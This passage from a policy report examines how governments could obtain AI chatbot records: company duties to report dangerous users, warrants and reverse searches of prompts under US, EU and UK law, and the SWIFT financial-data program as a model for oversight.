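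British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Canada considers a reporting law

British Columbia has also asked the federal government to change the law. In September 2026, its attorney general at the time proposed amending the Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", which would concern who is to blame after a crime. The province had earlier asked for something closer to a reporting duty, with the same thresholds for all AI companies across Canada (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

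Soon after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the federal government to bring chatbots under its planned online harms law. The government has since introduced Bill C-34, an online harms bill that touches on chatbots. Lee, a lawyer, considers the federal legislation slower and broader than this problem requires. Lee argues that British Columbia could pass its own reporting law in a single session, whereas the lawsuit could take years and depends on a duty that no court has recognised.

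Others disagree about how much to leave to the companies. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic, wants OpenAI's promises backed by enforceable duties. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that only people who profit from the product check the safety systems. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, would start by having companies publish the standards they use to escalate a case and, each year, the number of disclosures they make to governments. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could help develop uniform ones.

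Geist's proposal to publish figures before legislating makes sense, because a legislature that does not know how many users companies now flag, ban and refer cannot predict how many reports a new duty would produce. Publication need not delay a law by much, since OpenAI already counts its reports of child abuse material and could count referrals for violence in the same way.

### Duties in other countries

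The European Union and China already have reporting duties that could apply to chatbots. These duties differ in what a company must report and whether it must actively search for it.

| Rule | What the company reports | Does it have to search? |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | Nothing is compulsory; it may disclose urgent threats to life or safety | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | No general duty |
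| China's generative AI measures | Illegal content and users who engage in illegal activities | Yes, in practice |
| US child-abuse reporting law | Apparent child sexual abuse material and related crimes that it knows about | No |
| US bank rules | Suspicious transactions, generally of at least $5,000 | Yes |

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a company that stores information for its users to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a likely future crime. This requires less certainty than OpenAI's "credible and imminent" standard. However, lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a storage service, since people mainly use it to get answers.

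China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. The Measures hold providers responsible for what their models produce, so a provider that did not monitor its service would be taking a considerable risk.

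China's reporting duty covers any illegal activity, and the same Measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A company following them might have to report a dissident as well as a bomber. The consequences of a reporting law therefore depend on which crimes it covers, and a later government could add crimes to a law that was originally limited to threats to life.

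### What happened when banks had to report

US banks have had a similar duty for decades. They must send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in its 2023 financial year.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about the system in 2018. In one year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about 26,000 reports led to an inquiry, or roughly one for every 600 alerts.

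The banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful, and the 4% understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so a report that drew no response at first may help in a case years later. That benefit depends on keeping millions of reports about people who haven't been charged with a crime. The equivalent for AI companies would be a government database of alarming conversations, most of them written by people who never did anything violent.

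A bank report is also less useful as an immediate warning. Investigators tracing stolen money can often wait until several reports form a pattern, but police who receive a threat to a school have to decide that day whether to act.

### What happened with child-abuse reports

A duty to report dangerous users would look more like the law on child sexual abuse material, which AI companies already have to follow. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes companies' reports to police forces in the United States and abroad. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because companies began combining reports about the same widely shared image. OpenAI's reports add little to these totals.

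For a 2024 study of the system, researchers at Stanford University interviewed police officers, company staff and employees of the center. They found that officers received more reports than they could investigate and had trouble telling which were urgent. Many reports lacked the information needed to identify an offender. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%.

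Child-abuse reports have an advantage over warnings about violence because an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list. A violent conversation may not be a crime, and there is no list to compare it with. Reports about possible attackers would therefore probably lead to arrests less often. Arrests are an incomplete measure, though, because a police visit can also succeed by persuading someone to accept help.

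The system still finds children whom nobody else would have found, and few people would abolish it just because most reports lead to nothing. The Stanford findings suggest that a country adopting a new reporting duty should expand police capacity at the same time and require reports detailed enough to sort.

### Why companies would report too much

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines can lead banks to report too much. A bank that fails to report a real criminal can face a large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little. As fines rise, the bank reports more transactions, until the authorities cannot tell the important reports from the rest. Banks do face large penalties. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges over its failures to control money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

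AI companies could soon face similar incentives. Before the September filings over Tumbler Ridge, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms. If OpenAI loses the Tumbler Ridge cases, every provider will have a strong reason to report anything that might later look like a warning.

The earlier illustration, in which a search flagged 180 plotters and about a million innocent people, shows how strong the incentive to report every flag can be. Suppose that a company expects to pay $10 million for every plotter it flagged but did not report, and that an automated report costs it $5. Forwarding every flag would cost about $5 million. Having its own staff review the cases first would cost more than $8 million and would wrongly clear 18 plotters, exposing the company to another $180 million. It would therefore be cheaper for the company to forward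 every flag and leave the police to review the cases.

Legislators often offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. US banks have one for suspicious activity reports, which encourages them to report because even a wrongly suspected customer can't sue them over it. An AI company with the same protection would have even less reason to hold back a report based on weak evidence.

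To reduce over-reporting, the law would have to protect reasonable decisions not to report. A company might be immune if it followed a published threshold, had a trained person review the difficult cases and recorded the reasons for each decision. In the example, it would then owe nothing for the 18 plotters it had wrongly cleared. If an AI reviewer checked each of the million flags for ten cents, the checks and the 10,000 or so remaining reports would cost about $150,000, far less than forwarding everything. That excludes the trained reviewers' time, but they would need to read only the hardest cases.

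This kind of immunity would give companies less reason to improve their detection, since they could not be sued for missing a dangerous user. It would also deprive bereaved families of a claim they might otherwise have won. Regulators could reduce the first problem by withholding immunity from companies that fail regular tests of their detection. They could also recheck a random sample of the cases each company decided not to report.

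The threshold for reporting would need to be specific. OpenAI judged that the Tumbler Ridge shooter did not meet a "credible and imminent" threshold, while "any suspicion" would include thriller writers and frightened relatives. A workable rule might require signs that the user means to hurt real people, together with some step towards doing so, such as acquiring a weapon or studying a building. Reviewers would not need to know when the user planned to act. The rule would still miss people who hide their intentions, and reviewers would still disagree about many cases.

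### When a company's search counts as the government's

The US Constitution limits how far a reporting law can go. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and it usually requires police to get a warrant to read private messages. It does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. Under the private search doctrine, if OpenAI scans its logs to protect its business and then tells the police what it found, the police generally have not conducted a search.

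However, courts may treat a company as a government agent if the government prompts its search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some of the rules allowed railways to carry out tests but did not require them to. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment to those tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to testing, made clear that it favoured the tests and claimed a right to the results.

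A law ordering AI companies to scan every chat for signs of violence would involve the government much more directly. Courts could treat the scan as a warrantless search of millions of people, and judges might exclude the results from criminal trials. Police might still use a report to stop an attack, but prosecutors might lose the evidence they needed to convict the attacker.

Congress wrote the child-abuse reporting law to avoid this result. A provider must report material once it knows about it, and a large company can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report. But the law expressly does not require companies to monitor users or search for the material. Appeals courts have relied on this difference between reporting and searching. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", as de Mello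 Barreto recounts.

Banks have to look for suspicious transactions. Congress can require this because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. AI chats are more like email than bank records, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that email deserves more protection than ordinary business records. If the government copied the bank rules for AI companies, courts might well reject the comparison.

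If a law requires only reporting, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for dangerous users, as de Mello Barreto also points out. It could move its models onto users' devices or adopt encryption that hides prompts even from its own systems. Large providers currently have their own reasons to scan, including protecting their reputations and keeping criminals off their services, but lawsuits could weaken those reasons. British Columbia claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, a cautious company might stop promising to look for threats.

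If legislators tried to close the gap by penalising companies for threats they should have found, a court might treat the penalty as an order to scan, because the only safe way to comply would be to search everyone. A safer approach is to offer companies something in return for voluntary scanning, such as the immunity described above, although *Skinner* suggests that strong enough encouragement could also turn a company into a government agent.

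Even a voluntary search can raise a constitutional problem if nobody at the company reads what the software flags. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without an employee opening the files. The Ninth Circuit held that a police officer who then opened them needed a warrant, because the officer saw more than Google had. Other appeals courts have reached the opposite conclusion in similar cases. The software in *Wilson* matched the files to images that a Google employee had once viewed, whereas a violence classifier only estimates what a new conversation means. Police would therefore have a weaker case for opening a conversation without a warrant if no one at the company had read it, so a company that wants its reports to be usable should have an employee read the messages before reporting them.

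## Ordering a company to hand over particular records

Police who already have a suspect can order an AI company to produce that person's records, as they would with an email provider, without waiting for the company to report anything. The main American statute on such orders dates from 1986, and courts are only beginning to decide how it applies to conversations with software. Courts disagree about reverse searches, in which police know what someone typed but not who typed it.

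### Getting one user's chats

Suppose American detectives are investigating a man who has threatened a former colleague, and they know the email address he uses for ChatGPT. They can choose from three kinds of demand.

| Demand | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency | The records are relevant to an investigation | Basic account details, such as name, payment method and login times |
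| Court order under the Stored Communications Act | A judge | Specific facts suggesting the records are relevant and material | Other records about the account, but not the chats |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Prompts and outputs as well |

The detectives would probably start with a subpoena to confirm that the account is his. OpenAI's policy would require a warrant for them to read the chats. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is less clear because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The FBI still used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026).

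OpenAI would normally tell the man before handing anything over, which would give him a chance to object. When Google warns users of a demand, it typically tells them they can file a "motion to quash", which asks a court to cancel the demand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes this wording in a letter about a subpoena from US immigration authorities (EFF, 2026).

However, a judge can forbid the company to tell the user. OpenAI then sends its notice after the ban expires, when the police already have the chats. While the ban lasts, only the company can object. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) proposes letting customers appoint an independent third party in advance to defend their rights during such a ban. That would help a law firm more than a person with a free account, who is unlikely to have appointed anyone.

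Detectives often don't need records from the company because they can find the conversations on a suspect's phone. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The article also notes that chats generally lack the legal privilege that protects what people tell their lawyers, doctors or therapists.

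### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Act covers two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as email does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. If ChatGPT is either, the government generally needs a warrant for the contents of a chat. If it is neither, only the Constitution and OpenAI's own policy would prevent an agency from demanding chats with a subpoena.

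The Act may not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI's own model processes the prompt and generates the reply, whereas an email provider carries a message to someone else. In 2005, a federal court held that letting passengers book flights on its website did not bring the airline JetBlue under the Act. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI, too, is simply communicating with its customers. The rules for remote computing protect data only if a company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer, but OpenAI monitors chats for misuse and, unless users of personal accounts opt out, may train its models on them.

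Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party". Pfefferkorn adds that for more than 20 years, courts have readily treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications. They have also treated search queries as contents. Those cases help show that a chat is a communication, but OpenAI must also be the right kind of provider. The better argument on that point is probably that a chatbot processes whatever text its users submit, which is close to the ordinary meaning of remote computing.

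The government appears to agree that the Act applies. In a 2025 application for a warrant to OpenAI, a federal agent cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a warrant application for someone's email. Lawyers on a conference panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, though they warned that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. The recent Tumbler Ridge ruling went against OpenAI on this point, but only in a dispute about sealing court records.

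Even if the Act applies, on some readings the government can obtain content without a warrant once it is more than 180 days old or the user has opened it. Many chats would qualify, since ChatGPT keeps them until the user deletes them. Pell and Salgado would replace these exceptions with a single warrant rule and let courts exclude evidence the government obtained in breach of it. The Act currently provides no such remedy, so a defendant who wants to keep chats out of a trial has to rely on the Constitution. A Senate bill to update the Act's privacy rules went to the Judiciary Committee on 1 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4649* (2026).

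A ruling on chatbots could also matter outside criminal investigations. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Act's definitions of a provider have shaped other laws, including Section 702 and the law on data requests from foreign governments.

### Does the Constitution require a warrant?

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that a bank customer had voluntarily given the bank his cheques and deposit slips and had taken the risk that it would tell the government what they contained. Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers people dial. This reasoning is called the third-party doctrine. If it covered prompts, the Fourth Amendment would not protect a chat log from a subpoena.

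The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained at least a week of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one because the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and because the suspect had not really chosen to share them. A phone reports its location automatically, and few people can manage without one.

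The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The case concerned Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that users had chosen to turn the service on. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was still a search. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and the majority held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

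Much of the reasoning in *Chatrie* fits chatbots, although the decision does not mention them. The Court compared Location History to emails, documents and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Many people regard their ChatGPT history the same way. The panel described by Perkins Coie, which met before the decision, argued that chats deserve protection under *Carpenter* because they can contain a person's innermost thoughts and because AI tools are becoming as indispensable as phones. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Chatrie* for different reasons, would ask whether the records are a person's "papers" or "effects", and a long written conversation is closer to a paper than a list of coordinates is.

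The government's best remaining argument is probably that users share their prompts on purpose. Location History ran in the background, whereas a ChatGPT user types each message and sends it to a company that reserves the right to monitor it. The Court described sharing in the normal sense as "wanting a third party to see or use it", and a user does want OpenAI's model to use the prompt. But wanting software to answer a question is different from wanting employees to read it, and Google's software also has to process an email to deliver it. Most courts will therefore probably require a warrant for ordinary chats. The government would have a stronger case if the user had connected the chatbot to other companies' tools, because more businesses would have access to the text.

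The level of protection for account records is less certain. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) suggests that after *Chatrie*, agencies may need a warrant for some sensitive records that they now obtain with a lesser court order.

### The 2025 ChatGPT warrant

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) details the child-safety case mentioned earlier. An undercover agent from the federal agency Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator talked about using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and the answers he received.

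The agent included two of the prompts and ChatGPT's responses in a warrant application. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, address and payment data, as well as details of his other conversations. OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet whose contents are not public, and the government has arrested a suspect. *Forbes*, which first reported the case, called it the first known federal search warrant to ask OpenAI for user data.

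Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It sought the one account that had received two specific, lengthy responses, and the agent had good reason to believe that the account's owner ran the sites. A warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address would be much broader. It might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

Pfefferkorn is concerned about the next warrant. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously, and a description that fits only one account arguably meets that requirement. But if OpenAI can find one account from its prompts, it can presumably list every account that used a popular prompt. Pfefferkorn asks whether the company would fight a demand to identify people who had asked about a protest or an abortion, and whether prosecutors would look for a judge willing to approve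 it.

### How courts have ruled on reverse searches

A new kind of warrant can spread quickly, as geofence warrants did at Google. A geofence warrant requires a company to hand over data on every phone that was near a crime scene at a particular time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, they made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants.

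In *Chatrie*, police obtained one of these warrants after a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour period. It then provided a longer record for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Jackson pointed out that the police had originally asked for the additional data and identities of all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

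The Supreme Court held that this was a search but did not decide whether the warrant made it lawful. It left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant was specific enough. Justice Jackson would have held that at least the last two steps were unconstitutional, because the police chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this will happen here.

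Keyword warrants, which require a company to identify who searched for a particular term, are closer to a search of prompts. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court found one flawed but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, TechSpot reports. *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in Pennsylvania, was only the second such case to reach a state's highest court, according to EFF. In that case, police investigating a sexual assault guessed that the attacker had looked up the victim's name or address, and asked Google who had done so. The answer led them to a man who confessed to that assault and four others.

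In December 2025, three of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's seven justices concluded that the constitution does not protect such searches. A fourth said she would agree if she had to decide the point, but she did not think she had to, so there was no majority (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, 2025). The three justices reasoned that using the internet is voluntary, unlike the location tracking that comes with carrying a phone, according to Kim's summary in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*. Six months later, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar distinction in *Chatrie*, so other courts have less reason to follow the three justices.

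A warrant requirement alone does not keep a keyword search small. In 2023, the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes the secret court fight, in which Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" but lost and handed over the names.

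Some lawyers doubt that any reverse search is lawful. According to Pfefferkorn, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* leaves both arguments open.

### Prompts as search terms

A prompt can identify a person much more precisely than a location can, because many people may be in the same building but few type the same paragraph. The model's reply is often even more distinctive, since chatbots usually vary their wording when they answer the same question twice. Several hundred words of an exact reply will probably match only one conversation. Police may therefore be able to find a suspect's account from text that has nothing to do with a crime, such as a chatbot's poem that the suspect quoted in an online forum.

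Searching for a short or common prompt can return many people. If one in 100,000 of a billion users had asked how to open a particular kind of lock, a search would return 10,000 people. Police might also ask for everyone who had expressed a particular idea in any words, such as an interest in a certain school's entrances. The company would then need a classifier to decide which chats matched, and the results would include false alarms.

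A prompt also reveals more about a person than a location record does. A location record can place someone at a clinic without showing why they were there. EFF gives the examples of users asking "how to get abortion pills" or "how to escape an abusive relationship". Anyone who appears in the results of such a search has lost some privacy, even if the police never open the rest of the account.

Google's method of releasing location data in stages is harder to copy for AI chats. Removing the name from a list of coordinates gives some protection, although a trip home can still identify someone. Removing it from a chat gives less, because the text may include the user's employer, illness and children's names. It would be safer for the company to first tell the judge only how many accounts match the police's description. If only one matched, the judge could consider a warrant for that account.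 If 10,000 did, the police would need a narrower description before they received any text.

### How many requests governments make

Governments made about eleven times as many requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024. The table includes figures from three OpenAI reports and figures for Anthropic, whose latest published count covers the second half of 2025.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for chats | Emergency requests |
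|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are small for services of this size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so governments made about one request for chats per ten million weekly users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so very few of the users it bans can be the subject of a government demand.

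The companies do not always comply. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for chats, 146 of the 224 for account details and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic answered both requests for chats but only seven of the 20 for account details. The reports do not give a reason for each refusal, so it is unclear whether the companies were resisting excessive demands or had no matching records.

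Google's *Global requests for user information* also appears every six months, but it does not report Gemini separately. None of these counts shows how many people a reverse search affected before the company narrowed the results. Companies could publish how many reverse searches they receive and how many accounts match, which would show whether prompt warrants were becoming more common, as geofence warrants did.

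### Orders in the EU and the UK

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area. Under the company's January 2026 policy, a German prosecutor who wanted a user's chats generally had to go through the Irish authorities. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve an order for content, and the suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

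The regulation may raise the same problem as the American Act. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for them if storage is a "defining component" of the service. OpenAI could argue that people use ChatGPT for its answers and that storing them is secondary.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 avoids much of this difficulty because its definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing". An interception warrant for content usually needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. Details such as who used a service and when require a lesser authorisation, usually from an independent office. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has allowed British authorities to send some orders directly to American companies. Each order must specify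 a person, account or other identifier, so it would be hard to use one to search everyone's prompts.

### What targeted orders cannot find

A targeted order can also come too late. If police learn of a suspect six weeks after he used a model through an API, the provider may already have deleted the log under its 30-day retention limit, and a request to preserve data would save only the records that remained.

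The greater limitation is that police need some evidence before they can get the records, because they have to show a judge probable cause. In the ChatGPT case, the agent could point to the abuse sites and to text that the sites' administrator had quoted. In *Kurtz*, police had a victim's name and a reason to think that her attacker had searched for it.

Suppose that someone with no criminal record is planning to attack a school and has told only a chatbot. The police do not know that there is a plan, who is making it or which company's model the person is using, so they have nothing to put in a warrant application. After an attack, the police could probably obtain the whole conversation within days. To find it beforehand, they would need a tip from the company or from someone who knew the attacker, or the power to search the chats of people they have no reason to suspect.

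## Copying records in bulk, as the United States did with SWIFT payment messages

A government can search the records of people nobody suspects by first copying those records into its own database. The US Treasury has done this with bank payment messages since 2001 through the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP), which began in secret. Since 2010, a treaty with the European Union has set the terms for messages stored in Europe, and inspectors from both sides have repeatedly checked how the Treasury applies those terms.

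### From secret subpoenas to a treaty

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages, to hand over messages stored in the United States. SWIFT kept all its messages at the time on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in America, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The Treasury could therefore subpoena the record of a payment from Germany to Italy. It did not use warrants, and the Supreme Court's 1976 ruling on bank records gave bank customers little basis for demanding them.

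SWIFT complied, but later said it had obtained assurances about the purpose, confidentiality and oversight of the searches. Belgium's central bank had known about the arrangement since 2002. The public found out on 23 June 2006, when *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* reported it. That September, the Belgian government declared that SWIFT had broken Belgian and European privacy law. In November, the EU's national data protection authorities told SWIFT and the banks to end the violations immediately.

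The Treasury continued the program and in 2007 published written commitments about how it handled the data. The European Commission later appointed the French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière as an independent examiner to check whether the Treasury was keeping them. He found in two reports that it was, and that the program was valuable.

On 1 January 2010, SWIFT split its network into a European zone and an American one. It no longer kept copies of many European messages in the United States, so the American government needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February. Negotiators added safeguards, including a check by Europol, the EU's police agency. The Parliament accepted the second version in July, and it took effect on 1 August.

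Europeans won most of the terms only after a leak exposed the program and SWIFT moved the data out of reach of an ordinary subpoena. A government that can order companies on its own territory to hand over their logs has much less reason to accept similar limits.

### Requests that Europol has to check

The *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets the US Treasury use the data only to fight terrorism and its financing. Each request must explain why the data is necessary and be "tailored as narrowly as possible". Requests may not cover the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers within Europe.

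The Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol. If Europol confirms that the request meets these conditions, SWIFT must comply. SWIFT sends the messages itself and logs what it sends, so the Treasury never searches SWIFT's servers.

In November 2010, Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of national data protection authorities, examined the first four American requests. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* reports that the requests asked for broad types of data in abstract terms, which made it impossible to confirm that they were as narrow as the treaty required. Europol, which was responsible for checking the requests, had approved all four anyway. American officials had also given Europol some of their reasons orally, and nobody had recorded them, so the inspectors could not review them. Alexander Alvaro, the member of the European Parliament responsible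 for the agreement, said Europol seemed to be "rubberstamping" requests (EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards*).

Eurasia Review's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* reported that the first joint review by the EU and the United States, in February 2011, also recommended that the Treasury support its requests in a way others could verify. The paperwork improved. In 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator, examined the six most recent requests (EDPS, 2019). Statewatch's *Report on the inspection of Europol's compliance with Article 4* quotes its conclusion that "overall Europol manages well the verifications". The EDPS also wanted the Treasury to make changes between monthly requests easier to see.

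Between December 2018 and November 2021, the period of the sixth joint review, the Treasury sent Europol 33 requests, one a month except for three months during the pandemic. Europol took two days on average to check each request and did not need to ask for further information. That could mean the Treasury had learned what Europol wanted to see, or that Europol had stopped pressing for more. The supporting documents are classified, so readers can't tell which from the public record.

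The blog The European Citizen (2012) pointed out that Europol is also less impartial than a court because it can gain from leads in the data. The sixth review found that almost half of all leads went to Europol. Europol's defenders can reply that a police agency understands terrorist threats better than a judge, which helps it decide whether data from a particular country is necessary. The Commission accepted that argument but warned that Europol had to keep its counterterrorism work separate from its checks on the Treasury.

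Better documentation could not make the transfers small, because the Treasury narrows its requests by excluding countries and message types rather than by naming people. Its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, for example, recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two message types that had produced little, and adding three jurisdictions because of violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives. Within the remaining categories, SWIFT still sends messages about people with no connection to terrorism. In 2013, the Joint Supervisory Body described "massive data sets - mostly of non-suspects" and left legislators to decide whether the transfers were proportionate (Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*). In 2015, it still saw a "massive, regular, data transfer", according to Statewatch's *Report on the Europol's implementation of the TFTP agreement*.

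Nobody outside the program can say how much data the United States has copied. Under the treaty, reviewers are supposed to consider how many messages the Treasury has accessed, but the sixth review gives the number of searches instead. The Treasury argues that detailed figures on data volumes would show terrorists which message types and regions to avoid. A single worldwide total would probably reveal much less.

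### Searches that need a reason

Treasury analysts may search the data only if existing information gives "a reason to believe" the subject is connected to terrorism or its financing. They must record that connection, and the software will not run a search without it. The treaty also bans data mining and "any other type of algorithmic or automated profiling or computer filtering". An analyst can therefore look up a suspected bomber's payments but cannot use software to find customers whose payments resemble a bomber's.

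These rules keep the number of searches low, although the database is very large. The European Commission gives these figures for the three years to November 2021.

| Activity, December 2018 to November 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches by Treasury analysts | 29,807 |
| Searches that overseers questioned | 697 |
| Searches that overseers blocked | 114 |
| Search requests from EU countries and Europol | 508 |
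| Leads sent in reply to those requests | 47,845 |
| Leads the United States sent unprompted | 10,884 |
| Redress claims in the United States since 2010 | 0 |

The searches cover messages from banks around the world, and most involve neither the EU nor its residents. Analysts close many of the matching messages within seconds because they see that they are irrelevant. Someone who is not a suspect can appear in the results because they share a suspect's name or have sent the suspect money, but the Treasury passes on very few of the messages its analysts open.

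### Overseers inside the Treasury

The treaty provides for independent overseers who can question or block any search and demand more evidence of its link to terrorism. At the time of the sixth review, SWIFT had appointed three full-time overseers, and the European Commission, with American consent, had appointed one who held a security clearance. They worked inside the Treasury and saw most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day. The Treasury did not pass on results until the overseers had finished their review.

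The overseers blocked about one search in 260, each time because the search terms were too broad. The rate may be low because analysts wrote careful searches, knowing someone would read them, or because the overseers accepted the analysts' reasons too readily. The Treasury also has a reason of its own to avoid broad searches, since they return too many irrelevant messages. But the overseers did block some searches, and they could do so before anyone acted on the results.

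The overseers' workload was manageable. The Treasury ran about 830 searches a month, or roughly 40 each working day. The four overseers divided the searches among themselves to avoid reading the same one twice, so each would have had about ten a day to check.

Joint reviews also check the overseers. The EU's team includes representatives of two data protection authorities. In the second review, the teams made no checks based on log files (European Commission, 2012), but by the sixth, the EU's team could see the logs of all searches and chose 20 at random to examine more closely. It found no violations, although the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were still under way.

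A sample of 20 searches could easily miss a fairly common problem. If one search in 20 had broken the rules, there would have been almost 1,500 improper searches over the three years, but a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 36% of the time. The team therefore had to rely mainly on the overseers, who had seen every search. A sample of a few hundred would have tested the overseers' work much better.

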